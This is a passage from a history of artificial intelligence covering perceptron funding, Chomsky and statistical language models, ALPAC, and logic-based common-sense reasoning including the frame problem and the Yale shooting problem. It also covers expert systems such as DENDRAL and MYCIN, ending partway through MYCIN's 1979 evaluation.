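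Funding was also a factor. The Office of Naval Research typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's money for AI went to the symbolic laboratories at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office said that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before 1969, because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron earlier, doubted that more money would have helped, because the electronics of the time were not good enough. Rosenblatt continued working on perceptrons until his death in 1971.

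Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and said that he and Minsky had thought perceptron research was wasting money. But he denied that they had tried to prove neural networks useless. He argued that AI researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, and so read a study of what one mechanism could not do as a judgment on the whole approach. Minsky had sounded less regretful in 1981, when he said of the thousands of earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those".

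In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the standard reading of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* prevailed because symbolic AI had by then become an established field with its own money and authority. He points out that the book's theorems covered one layer and did not require anyone to give up on deeper networks. His argument explains well how people came to treat a guess about deeper networks as a proof. It explains less well why Widrow and the SRI group stopped, since they had their own funding and stopped largely because they were stuck. They needed backpropagation, a training method that became widely known only in 1986. Even then Papert was unimpressed, noting that a small network had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn "exclusive or".

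### Chomsky's two sentences

Statistical work on language had a separate setback. In 1948 Claude Shannon modelled messages as sequences of symbols with probabilities, and for some years psychologists and linguists eagerly borrowed the idea. Shannon warned in 1956 that its popularity could collapse overnight.

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, which compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky reasoned that probably neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English, although every speaker can tell them apart.

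This is correct for a model that only counts pairs of words. If "colorless green" and "green colorless" both have a count of zero, both sentences get a probability of zero. But a model can also group words into classes, as the taggers did with nouns and verbs, and estimate the probability of a new pair from the classes:

$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \sum_c P(c \mid w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the classes. The word "colorless" makes some classes likely to come next, and each class makes some words likely, so a pair that never occurred in the training text can still get a sensible probability. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a model of this kind on newspaper text, with 16 classes learned during training. It gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

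Pereira's result refutes the claim about "any" statistical model. Being probable is still different from being grammatical, since a common mistake can be more probable than a rare correct sentence. The calculation would also have been hard to do in 1957, when linguists had no large collection of text that a computer could read.

In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Liberman points out that Chomsky never justified the assertion further. It was persuasive anyway, and Chomsky's book opened up mathematical questions about grammar that kept researchers busy for decades. When Kenneth Church, later a leading advocate of statistical methods, was a student at MIT in the late 1970s, Liberman suggested that he attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church responded by quoting one of his AI professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a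 mistake."

### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

Governments had paid for machine translation since the early 1950s, especially from Russian into English. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in the field, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. Choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word often takes general knowledge of the world, which he thought a computer could never have. People would therefore have to accept poor translations or pay someone to correct them, and he did not think machines were worth the cost compared with human translators.

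The US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) came to much the same conclusion in 1966, under the chairmanship of John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought the government did not need it anyway. It recommended spending the money on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, which might lead to other applications and a better understanding of language.

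Critics replied that the committee had considered little beyond the US government's need for translations from Russian, relied on out-of-date information and undervalued rough translations. Funding still fell sharply, and Hirst reports in *Computational Linguistics* that projects closed in Europe and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. In 1968 the field's professional association removed "Machine Translation" from its name.

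The ALPAC report set back learning from data indirectly. Most of the translation systems it condemned used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and some of the research it favoured instead included collecting and annotating text. But machine translation, a large practical problem with plenty of example translations, no longer had a sponsor.

In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce wrote that speech recognition attracted money in the way that schemes for extracting gold from the sea did, and that "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He argued that the goal was out of reach because a machine that could type whatever anybody said would need the intelligence and knowledge of a native speaker. He also argued that the research was not science, writing that "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." In his account, researchers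 would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite that the next project could use.

Pierce's complaint about method was sound, because without a fixed test nobody could tell whether a new recogniser was better than an old one. But groups that measured progress on shared data later built useful recognisers without the native speaker's knowledge that he had claimed was necessary. Liberman judged that the letter did even more damage at the time than ALPAC. For about a decade, most American groups either left the field or worked only on small problems, such as recognising single words from a short list spoken by one person.

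### Where the work survived

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a learning machine that even Minsky and Papert admired. It scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces it was ahead. It then looked several moves ahead, scored those positions, and adjusted its weights to bring its first score closer to the result of looking ahead. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

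Each weight depended on a running estimate of how useful its feature had been. In the first 31 trials, each new result counted for 1/16 of the estimate, so a few lucky games could not change it much. That share then fell in steps to 1/256 and stayed there, so older results gradually counted for less.

Minsky and Papert thought the learning worked because Samuel had chosen the features himself. They wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They objected to the hope that random wiring and enough examples would be sufficient.

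Engineers who worked on recognising printed characters, sounds and images had fewer objections to learning from examples. *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968), a chapter of *Perceptrons* that Minsky and Papert also circulated as a memo, surveys some of their methods. If the tests on a picture are independent within each category, the best possible decision uses a weighted sum like the perceptron's, and one can work out the weights by counting how often each test comes out positive. The nearest-neighbour method stores every example and gives a new case the category of the most similar one. Minsky and Papert thought this probably worked well on many real problems, but it needed more memory and computing than most people had available.

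The training rule that Widrow and Marcian Hoff developed for neural networks in 1959 spread through the telephone system in adaptive filters, each of which Widrow described as "a neural net with one neuron". Engineers at Bell Laboratories put these filters into modems to correct for the distortion on each line, and later into devices that cancelled echoes.

By the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. Pattern recognition researchers in engineering schools continued to study learning machines. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, traces machine learning to this community, which in the 1950s and 1960s built machines that learned from examples to imitate human judgement. According to Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, these researchers valued learning partly because they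 thought it let a machine be original and cope with cases its designers had not foreseen. But by the 1960s they could not agree on how to compare recognition systems or on what made their subject a discipline of its own, a problem much like the one Pierce saw in speech recognition.

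## The attempt to write common sense in logic, 1958–1990

John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, wanted the same flexibility as the pattern recognition researchers but expected to get it from logic. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, he proposed a program called the advice taker. People would improve it by telling it facts, written as logical sentences, without needing to know how it worked inside. The program would deduce for itself a wide range of immediate consequences from them, which was how McCarthy defined common sense.

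The Logic Theorist had also handled logical sentences, but only as problems to solve. Its rules of thumb were in the program code, so improving them meant reprogramming. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) called the usual way of teaching computers "education by brain surgery". He preferred to give programs facts as logical sentences, because a program can use the same fact for many purposes, and the person who supplies the fact does not have to know those purposes.

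### A trip to the airport

McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to be at the airport. The program starts with the facts that the desk and the car are at home and that the home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules, such as that one can walk between any two places at home and drive between any two places in the county. From these it deduces that driving would get the man to the airport, that he has to be at the car to drive, and that he can walk to the car. The last line of the deduction is an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

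Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who would soon argue that machine translation could not succeed, was in the audience. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said McCarthy's talk belonged in "the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion did not follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight, and that McCarthy had left time out of the argument. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to find the few relevant to the problem, which he did not believe any program could do.

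McCarthy answered that he had meant to illustrate a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. He agreed that real problems would need a far more complex model, but he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that the complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. Research over the next thirty years largely contradicted this prediction.

### Situations, proofs and plans

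In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts, and the "heuristic" part finds the solution. They thought that most AI research had gone into finding solutions, and they wrote only about representation. They imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that would leave the search to people and only check their proofs, much as proof assistants do today.

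They also suggested that simulating natural selection among computer programs could produce artificial intelligence without anyone understanding it. They conceded that this might work, but preferred to understand intelligence first, partly because a program its designer did not understand "might get out of control".

Their notation, the situation calculus, made up for the missing time in the airport example. A situation is the state of the world at one moment. A fact that can change, such as where the man is, holds in some situations and not in others. $\mathrm{Result}(a, s)$ is the situation that follows when someone does action $a$ in situation $s$. If the man starts in $S_0$, walks to the car and drives to the airport, he ends up in

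$$\mathrm{Result}(\mathrm{drive}, \mathrm{Result}(\mathrm{walk}, S_0))$$

In 1965 J. Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule that a computer could use for deduction in place of the many rules of ordinary logic. From "A or B" and "not A or C", a program using resolution can conclude "B or C". If the statements contain variables, the program first finds values that make the two versions of A match. To prove a statement, it assumes the statement is false and tries to reach a contradiction.

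Suppose the program knows that the man can walk to anything at home, which is the same as "$x$ is not at home, or he can walk to $x$". It also knows that the car is at home. The proof that he can walk to the car takes three lines:

1. He cannot walk to the car. (This is the opposite of what the program wants to prove.)
2. The car is not at home. (This follows from line 1 and the rule about walking, with $x$ = car.)
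3. Contradiction. (Line 2 conflicts with the fact that the car is at home.)

Robinson proved that if a set of statements is contradictory, resolution can always find the contradiction eventually. If there is no contradiction, the program may run forever.

Cordell Green used resolution to make plans. He had the program prove that there is a situation in which the goal holds. To finish the proof, the program had to find such a situation, and the situation's name contained the plan. In the airport example, the name is the expression above, which gives the steps when read from the inside out.

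The idea was elegant but worked only on small problems. Resolution can combine any two statements that match, and most combinations have nothing to do with the goal. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that such programs commonly generated many useless conclusions before reaching the right one, and that Green's poor results had led people to use logic in more restricted ways. Resolution was a better rule of inference, but it did not solve the problem Bar-Hillel had raised of how a program would find the relevant facts.

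### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes also found that axioms describing what an action changes don't establish what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One axiom gives an object's colour after somebody paints it, and another gives its position after somebody moves it. If somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the axioms imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because none of them rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

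The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves alone. This example needs two, one saying that moving does not change colour and one saying that painting does not change position. In general, if there are $M$ actions and $N$ properties, and each action changes $k$ of the properties, the number of frame axioms is

$$M \times (N - k)$$

If there are 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, 500 axioms are needed to describe the changes and another 99,500 to state which properties each action leaves unchanged. Some of the 99,500 will also be wrong in special cases. For example, moving an object doesn't normally change its color, but moving it into a pot of paint does.

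Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided the problem in STRIPS (1971), a planner for Shakey, the mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS kept a list of the facts that were currently true. Each action had conditions that had to hold first, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Moving the object deleted "the object is in the house" and added "the object is in the garden". STRIPS left every other fact unchanged, so nobody had to write frame axioms. It still used a theorem prover to check what was true within one situation, but it chose its actions by means-ends analysis, as the General Problem Solver had.

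STRIPS's assumption that an action changes only what its description mentions was convenient, but it could give wrong results. If a spoon is resting in a teacup and the robot moves the cup, the spoon moves too, but a STRIPS action that mentions only the cup leaves the spoon's recorded location unchanged. The assumption was also built into the program, which could not represent it or reason about it. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2006) describes STRIPS as a standing challenge to logicists to do within logic what it did outside.

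### Rules with exceptions

Between about 1970 and 1975, AI researchers disagreed over whether to store knowledge as sentences or as procedures. Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Carl Hewitt favored procedures. One of their side's main arguments was that ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. Someone who learns that McCarthy owns a car may conclude that it makes sense to ask him for a ride, then drop the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired.

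Programmers were already writing rules of this kind without a theory behind them. Sandewall's Lisp A system had an "unless" operator in 1967. Terry Winograd contributed one called "thnot" to Hewitt's language Planner, which succeeded whenever the program tried and failed to prove something. But it could be hard to see what a large set of such rules implied.

Three theories appeared in 1980. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, the rule about the car looks like this:

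$$\frac{\mathrm{OwnsCar}(x) \;:\; \mathbf{M}\,\mathrm{CanGiveRide}(x)}{\mathrm{CanGiveRide}(x)}$$

The $\mathbf{M}$ means "it is consistent to suppose that". If $x$ owns a car, and nothing in the program's set of beliefs contradicts $x$ being able to give a ride, the program concludes that $x$ can. If the program also contains a rule that people can't give rides in cars being repaired, then adding the fact that $x$'s car is being repaired means the first rule no longer applies.

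With default rules, the definition of what a program can conclude is circular, because it depends on what the program cannot conclude. Reiter dealt with this by defining "extensions", sets of beliefs that contain the known facts and everything the default rules call for, given the rest of the set. Some theories have more than one extension. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, then Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

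Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle put the "consistent" operator into the logical language itself. McCarthy's circumscription kept classical logic but considered only those models (possible worlds that fit the axioms) in which as few things as possible are abnormal. His example was someone who wants to cross a river by boat. Nobody could list everything that might prevent the crossing, from a missing oar to a fence down the middle of the river. Circumscription assumes that the only obstacles are those the known facts require.

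Circumscription also seemed to solve the frame problem. Researchers could state in a single axiom that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, then use circumscription to keep abnormal events to a minimum.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tested this in 1986 on a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person, whom later writers named Fred and sometimes turned into a turkey. The story has four axioms, as Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, set them out:

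$$
\begin{aligned}
(1)\quad & \mathrm{Holds}(\mathrm{alive}, S_0)\\
(2)\quad & \mathrm{Holds}(\mathrm{loaded}, \mathrm{Result}(\mathrm{load}, s))\\
(3)\quad & \mathrm{Holds}(\mathrm{loaded}, s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{alive}, \mathrm{shoot}, s) \wedge \mathrm{Holds}(\mathrm{dead}, \mathrm{Result}(\mathrm{shoot}, s))\\
(4)\quad & \mathrm{Holds}(f, s) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Ab}(f, e, s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Holds}(f, \mathrm{Result}(e, s))
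\end{aligned}
$$

Fred is alive at the start, and loading the gun makes it loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills him, and is abnormal ($\mathrm{Ab}$) with respect to his being alive. The last axiom, which was meant to replace all the frame axioms, is that any fact $f$ survives any event $e$ unless the combination is abnormal. No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing.

At least one abnormality has to occur. If there were none, the gun would stay loaded during the wait, and then axiom 3 would make the shot abnormal. The question is which worlds have only one, and there are two:

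| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | Fred stops being alive when shot |
| Unwanted model | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

In the unwanted model the gun unloads itself for no reason and Fred survives. The model satisfies all four axioms, because axiom 3 applies only to a loaded gun and axiom 4 allows a fact to change if the change counts as abnormal. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription does not favor either. Only statements true in both models follow from it, so it does not determine whether Fred is alive or dead at the end of the story.

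A person builds the intended model by starting at the beginning and assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens. Working backward from the end gives the unwanted model. If the shot did nothing abnormal, the gun was not loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. The logics had no way to require that these assumptions be made in order of time. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's and McDermott's logics failed in the same way.

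### The repairs

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring worlds in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This gives the expected result that Fred dies, but it gives odd answers to other questions. If somebody parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, Shoham's rule puts the theft at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also objected to such repairs on principle. The logic was supposed to show which conclusions were reasonable, but researchers were now adjusting it until it gave the conclusions they already wanted. They wrote that the special axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

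Andrew Baker and Matthew Ginsberg proposed a more natural repair in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989). They argued that whether an action is abnormal in a situation should not depend on how the situation came about. In Baker's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), extra axioms guarantee that a situation exists for every combination of facts, including one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting in that situation is abnormal even if the situation never occurs in the story. Both models therefore contain this abnormality, but the unwanted model also contains the gun unloading itself. The unwanted model is no longer minimal, so it follows that Fred dies.

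Reiter later managed without nonmonotonic logic. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, used one "successor-state axiom" for each fact, listing everything that can make the fact true or false. For the shooting story, with the rule that firing empties the gun, there are two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Loaded}(\mathrm{Result}(a, s)) &\leftrightarrow a = \mathrm{load} \,\vee\, (\mathrm{Loaded}(s) \wedge a \neq \mathrm{shoot})\\
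\mathrm{Alive}(\mathrm{Result}(a, s)) &\leftrightarrow \mathrm{Alive}(s) \wedge \neg(a = \mathrm{shoot} \wedge \mathrm{Loaded}(s))
\end{aligned}
$$

Under one axiom, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading, or if the gun was loaded before and the action wasn't shooting. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun stays loaded, and ordinary deduction then proves that Fred dies. The example with 1,000 properties needs 1,000 such axioms instead of 99,500 frame axioms. But someone has to assert that the list of causes is complete. If a new action can unload the gun, the old axiom is false and has to be replaced, whereas McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program just by telling it more.

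Reiter's axioms made the facts short to write down but did not shorten the reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem from the inferential one in this way. To describe the whole world after twenty actions, a program using these axioms has to work out each of the 1,000 properties again after each action, which takes 20,000 steps. STRIPS updates only the properties that each action changes.

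The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". That seems right for well-defined problems. Brachman and Levesque's teaching slides (2005) list several other gaps in the basic situation calculus. The calculus could not express how long an action takes or that two actions happen at once, and it assumed that nothing happens except the named actions. Later versions filled some of these gaps.

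Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for a broader question. A robot that has just moved a teacup has to decide which of its beliefs to reconsider, and almost any of them could matter in some circumstances. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. It is close to the question Bar-Hillel asked in 1958. Reiter's axioms do not answer it, because whoever writes them has already decided which facts are relevant.

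### Expressive power against speed

Even with the right facts, a program has to reach its conclusions in a reasonable time. A stack of three blocks shows the difficulty. The top block is green, the bottom one is blue, and the middle one's colour is unknown. A green block must be directly on top of a block that isn't green, but proving this means considering two cases. If the middle block is green, it is on the blue one, and if it isn't, the green top block is on it.

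A database that stores only definite facts can't represent this problem properly, because it has to record the middle block's colour or leave it out. Logic can represent it, but the program then has to consider both cases. Twenty blocks of unknown colour, each either green or not, give about a million cases. Shortcuts often exist, but no known method always finds one.

Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued in the mid-1980s that there is a fundamental trade-off between what a language can express and how easily a program can reason with it. The more the language can express, and especially the more it can leave open, the harder it is to work out what follows. They studied small languages for describing categories, in which the main task was to decide whether one category includes another. In one of these languages, a program could always do this quickly. Adding a single feature, the ability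 to narrow a relation, as from "child" to "child who is a doctor", made the task intractable, meaning that in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the descriptions.

Designers could therefore restrict the language, accept that the program might not finish, or accept that it would miss some conclusions. McCarthy recognised in 1987 that practical systems used restricted languages to run fast. He expected this to last only until somebody found better ways to control general reasoning. Levesque and Brachman's result gave a reason to doubt that, since good control can avoid many bad cases but can't remove the worst ones.

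### McDermott's critique

McDermott had co-written one of the three nonmonotonic logics and spent years trying to formalise common sense. In 1987 he published "A Critique of Pure Reason", which argued that the logicist programme would not work.

McDermott began with the case for writing common sense in logic, which he thought attractive. Intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge and must represent it somehow, so it would be sensible to write the knowledge down before writing the programs. This requires a notation whose meaning does not depend on any particular program, and logic is the obvious candidate. But the approach also requires much of everyday thinking to be deduction. McDermott rejected this, writing, "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it became empty is finding a plausible cause, which the evidence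 does not prove.

McDermott considered six defences of writing common sense in logic. One was nonmonotonic logic, but he and Steve Hanks had already damaged that defence with their Yale shooting problem. Another was a "meta-theory", a second body of knowledge about how to use the first. He complained that a meta-theory with no limits on what it could do was just programming under another name.

McCarthy answered in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986). He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but said it takes deduction too. His group had solved the shooting problem in a few months, by two different methods, and he expected to solve the next such problem. He wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a method that was "a lot better and isn't just logic in disguise". He also admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down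 what people know separately from how they use it, and that an adequate formal account of everyday physics would take years and "probably require a touch of genius".

Another note of the same date in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), answers McDermott's remark about deduction more directly. It argues that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out as deductions, whether or not people reach them that way. Somebody who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but this inference became a deduction only after people had developed a theory of geometry. The note predicts that everyday physics will need the same slow work. This is a good reply to McDermott's argument in principle, but it offers less to anyone who wanted a working program within a few years.

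Doyle, McDermott's former co-author, mostly agreed with him. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that reasoning is something an agent does, that most valid conclusions are a waste of time, and that a set of beliefs doesn't determine which ones are worth drawing. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on what they wanted. He treated a default rule as a preference for making a certain assumption. He thought McDermott was too gloomy in concluding that the only option left was to start programming, because researchers could still specify an agent's goals and plans precisely before writing any code, using other mathematics besides logic.

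Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto objected to writing down the knowledge first. In their experience, much of what experts know isn't in textbooks and emerges only when they watch a program make mistakes. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) therefore recommended going back and forth between program and expert, and called the alternative a return to "Aristotelian science at its worst". Hewitt thought contradiction was the deeper problem. In his draft reply, *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) imagined collecting different experts' beliefs about the safety of a nuclear power station. Some of these beliefs would imply that the plant is safe and others that it isn't. Classical logic can't settle such a disagreement, and it lets one prove anything from a contradiction.

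McCarthy's bet was fair, but he lost it in the long run. The methods that eventually handled everyday language and common sense much better learned from data, and nobody can read their knowledge as a list of sentences. This was hard to foresee in 1987, when McCarthy noted that most approaches modelled on biology had "dried up". By then he was writing that human-level intelligence might take five years or five hundred. Probability was already a more immediate rival to logic. McCarthy thought nobody had worked out which probabilistic sentences a program should use, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the decade methods such as Bayesian networks were clearly better than nonmonotonic logic for many kinds of uncertain reasoning.

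### What logic delivered

The restricted uses of logic did better than the general one. Prolog, a programming language that came out of work by Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski in the early 1970s, allows only Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B and so on, then C". A Horn clause can't say "C or D", so the program never has to reason by cases as in the puzzle of the three blocks. The airport rule and its fact become two lines of Prolog:

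```
can_walk(X) :- at(X, home).
at(car, home).
```

To find an X that the man can walk to, Prolog works backwards from the question and returns "car". It carries out the resolution proof above, with the search order fixed so that the programmer can predict it. But this order makes Prolog loop endlessly if McCarthy's transitive rule (X is at Z if X is at some Y and Y is at Z) comes before the facts.

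Prolog and databases also routinely used a simple kind of nonmonotonic reasoning. If a system finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna in its data, it answers that there isn't one. This is safe for an airline's complete list of flights but not for most other knowledge.

Planning programs kept the STRIPS way of describing actions, and later ones gained a lot from satisfiability solvers. A satisfiability solver takes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" and looks for an assignment of true or false to each letter that makes the whole formula true. Hao Wang's first program had worked on a closely related problem, since a statement is a theorem exactly when no assignment makes its negation true. The number of possible assignments doubles with every letter, but from the mid-1990s, solvers that reached a dead end used resolution to find the cause and added a condition to the formula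 to rule it out. They could soon handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of letters, and chip designers used them to look for errors in circuits.

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned planning into a propositional satisfiability problem. They fixed a number of steps, gave each fact and each action its own variable at every step, and used a solver to check whether the goal could be true at the end. The formula contains frame axioms for every fact at every step, which a short program generates. A person still has to list the actions and what each one changes.

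## Expert systems and hand-coded knowledge, 1965–1993

From the late 1960s, while the logicists continued their work, most symbolic AI researchers put less effort into general methods of reasoning and more into storing what people know about particular subjects, mostly as rules and tables with no formal logic behind them. In her 1983 textbook, quoted in Communications of the ACM, Elaine Rich counted "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a former student of Herbert Simon, concluded that it was "better to be knowledgeable than smart", according to Insight's *A Discipline Seeks to Grasp the Fleeting Silicon Logician* (1988).

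### Frames and DENDRAL

From 1974 Marvin Minsky argued for storing knowledge in frames. A frame describes a type of object or event, and its slots hold facts, default values or small procedures. A frame for kitchens might look like this:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Kind of | Room |
| Walls | 4 (a default that comes from the frame for rooms) |
| Contains | Stove, sink (defaults) |
| Floor area | Procedure: multiply length by width |

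Given only the fact that Ann is in her kitchen, a program using frames can assume that the room has four walls and a sink. If somebody adds that a plumber has taken the sink away, the program changes that one slot and keeps the rest. Frames therefore handled exceptions, as Reiter's default rules did, but usually without a theory of which conclusions followed from them. A program might again classify Richard Nixon as a pacifist or not, depending on whether it checked the frame for Quakers or the one for Republicans first. Object-oriented programming, developed at about the same time, uses the same kind of inheritance.

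Feigenbaum was more interested in what specialists know. In 1965 he began work on DENDRAL with the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The program worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the pieces. The formula alone allows too many structures. Ten carbon and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 structures, and 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319. DENDRAL used chemists' rules to limit which structures it considered. Insight reported that after years of refinement it could analyse molecules as well as a good chemist.

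### MYCIN's rules

DENDRAL's rules were all-or-nothing, but doctors tend to say that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis. This caused difficulties for MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism.

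MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One rule, paraphrased from *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976), is that if an organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test) and rod-shaped, and grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Suppose MYCIN assigns certainties of 1.0 to the stain, 0.8 to the shape and 0.6 to growth in air. It takes the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty in the whole "if" part, then multiplies that by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion.

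Several rules may support the same conclusion. If two of them give it positive factors $X$ and $Y$, the combined factor is

$$X + Y(1 - X)$$

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (2016) uses a Sherlock Holmes example to illustrate how certainty factors combine. Two neighbours telephone Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A call from Dr Watson, a practical joker, has a factor of 0.5, and one from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons has 0.9. The second call removes nine-tenths of the doubt left by the first, so together they give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

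Evidence on opposite sides caused trouble at first, because MYCIN simply subtracted the total against a conclusion from the total for it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the project, describes a case in which eight or nine rules bring a conclusion to 0.999 and a single rule against it has a factor of 0.8. Subtraction leaves 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977 it used a different formula when one factor was positive and the other negative:

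$$\frac{X + Y}{1 - \min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

In the same case this gives 0.199 / 0.2, which is more than 0.99.

MYCIN's certainty factors had no firm basis in probability theory, and Heckerman points out that they assume a kind of independence between pieces of evidence that is rare in practice. But their exact values made little difference to MYCIN's advice. In 1979 two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded every rule's factor to the nearest 0.2 and reran ten meningitis cases. The list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs never changed. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the drugs changed in three cases. Part of the reason is that one drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could recommend the right treatment without the right diagnosis.

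### Backward chaining

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, as the Logic Theorist had. It began every consultation with a rule that was, in effect, "if there is an organism that requires treatment, find the best drugs for it". To apply this rule, it had to determine whether there was such an organism. Under another rule, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so MYCIN next had to determine whether the patient's organism was significant. Under one of the rules for that, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body probably is. MYCIN had no rule for working out where the sample had come from, so it prompted the doctor for the answer.

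This method, called backward chaining, kept the questions relevant to the patient. It also made knowledge easy to add, because MYCIN listed each new rule under the conclusion it supported and found it there the next time it needed that conclusion. MYCIN normally asked for laboratory results directly and tried to work out everything else before asking. The doctor could answer "unknown" or attach a certainty to an answer, and could type WHY to see the reasoning behind a question.

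### MYCIN against the doctors

Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN with doctors in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, ranging from a medical student to five faculty specialists, prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

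Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. The specialists did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable and leaves out the three middle-ranked faculty specialists.

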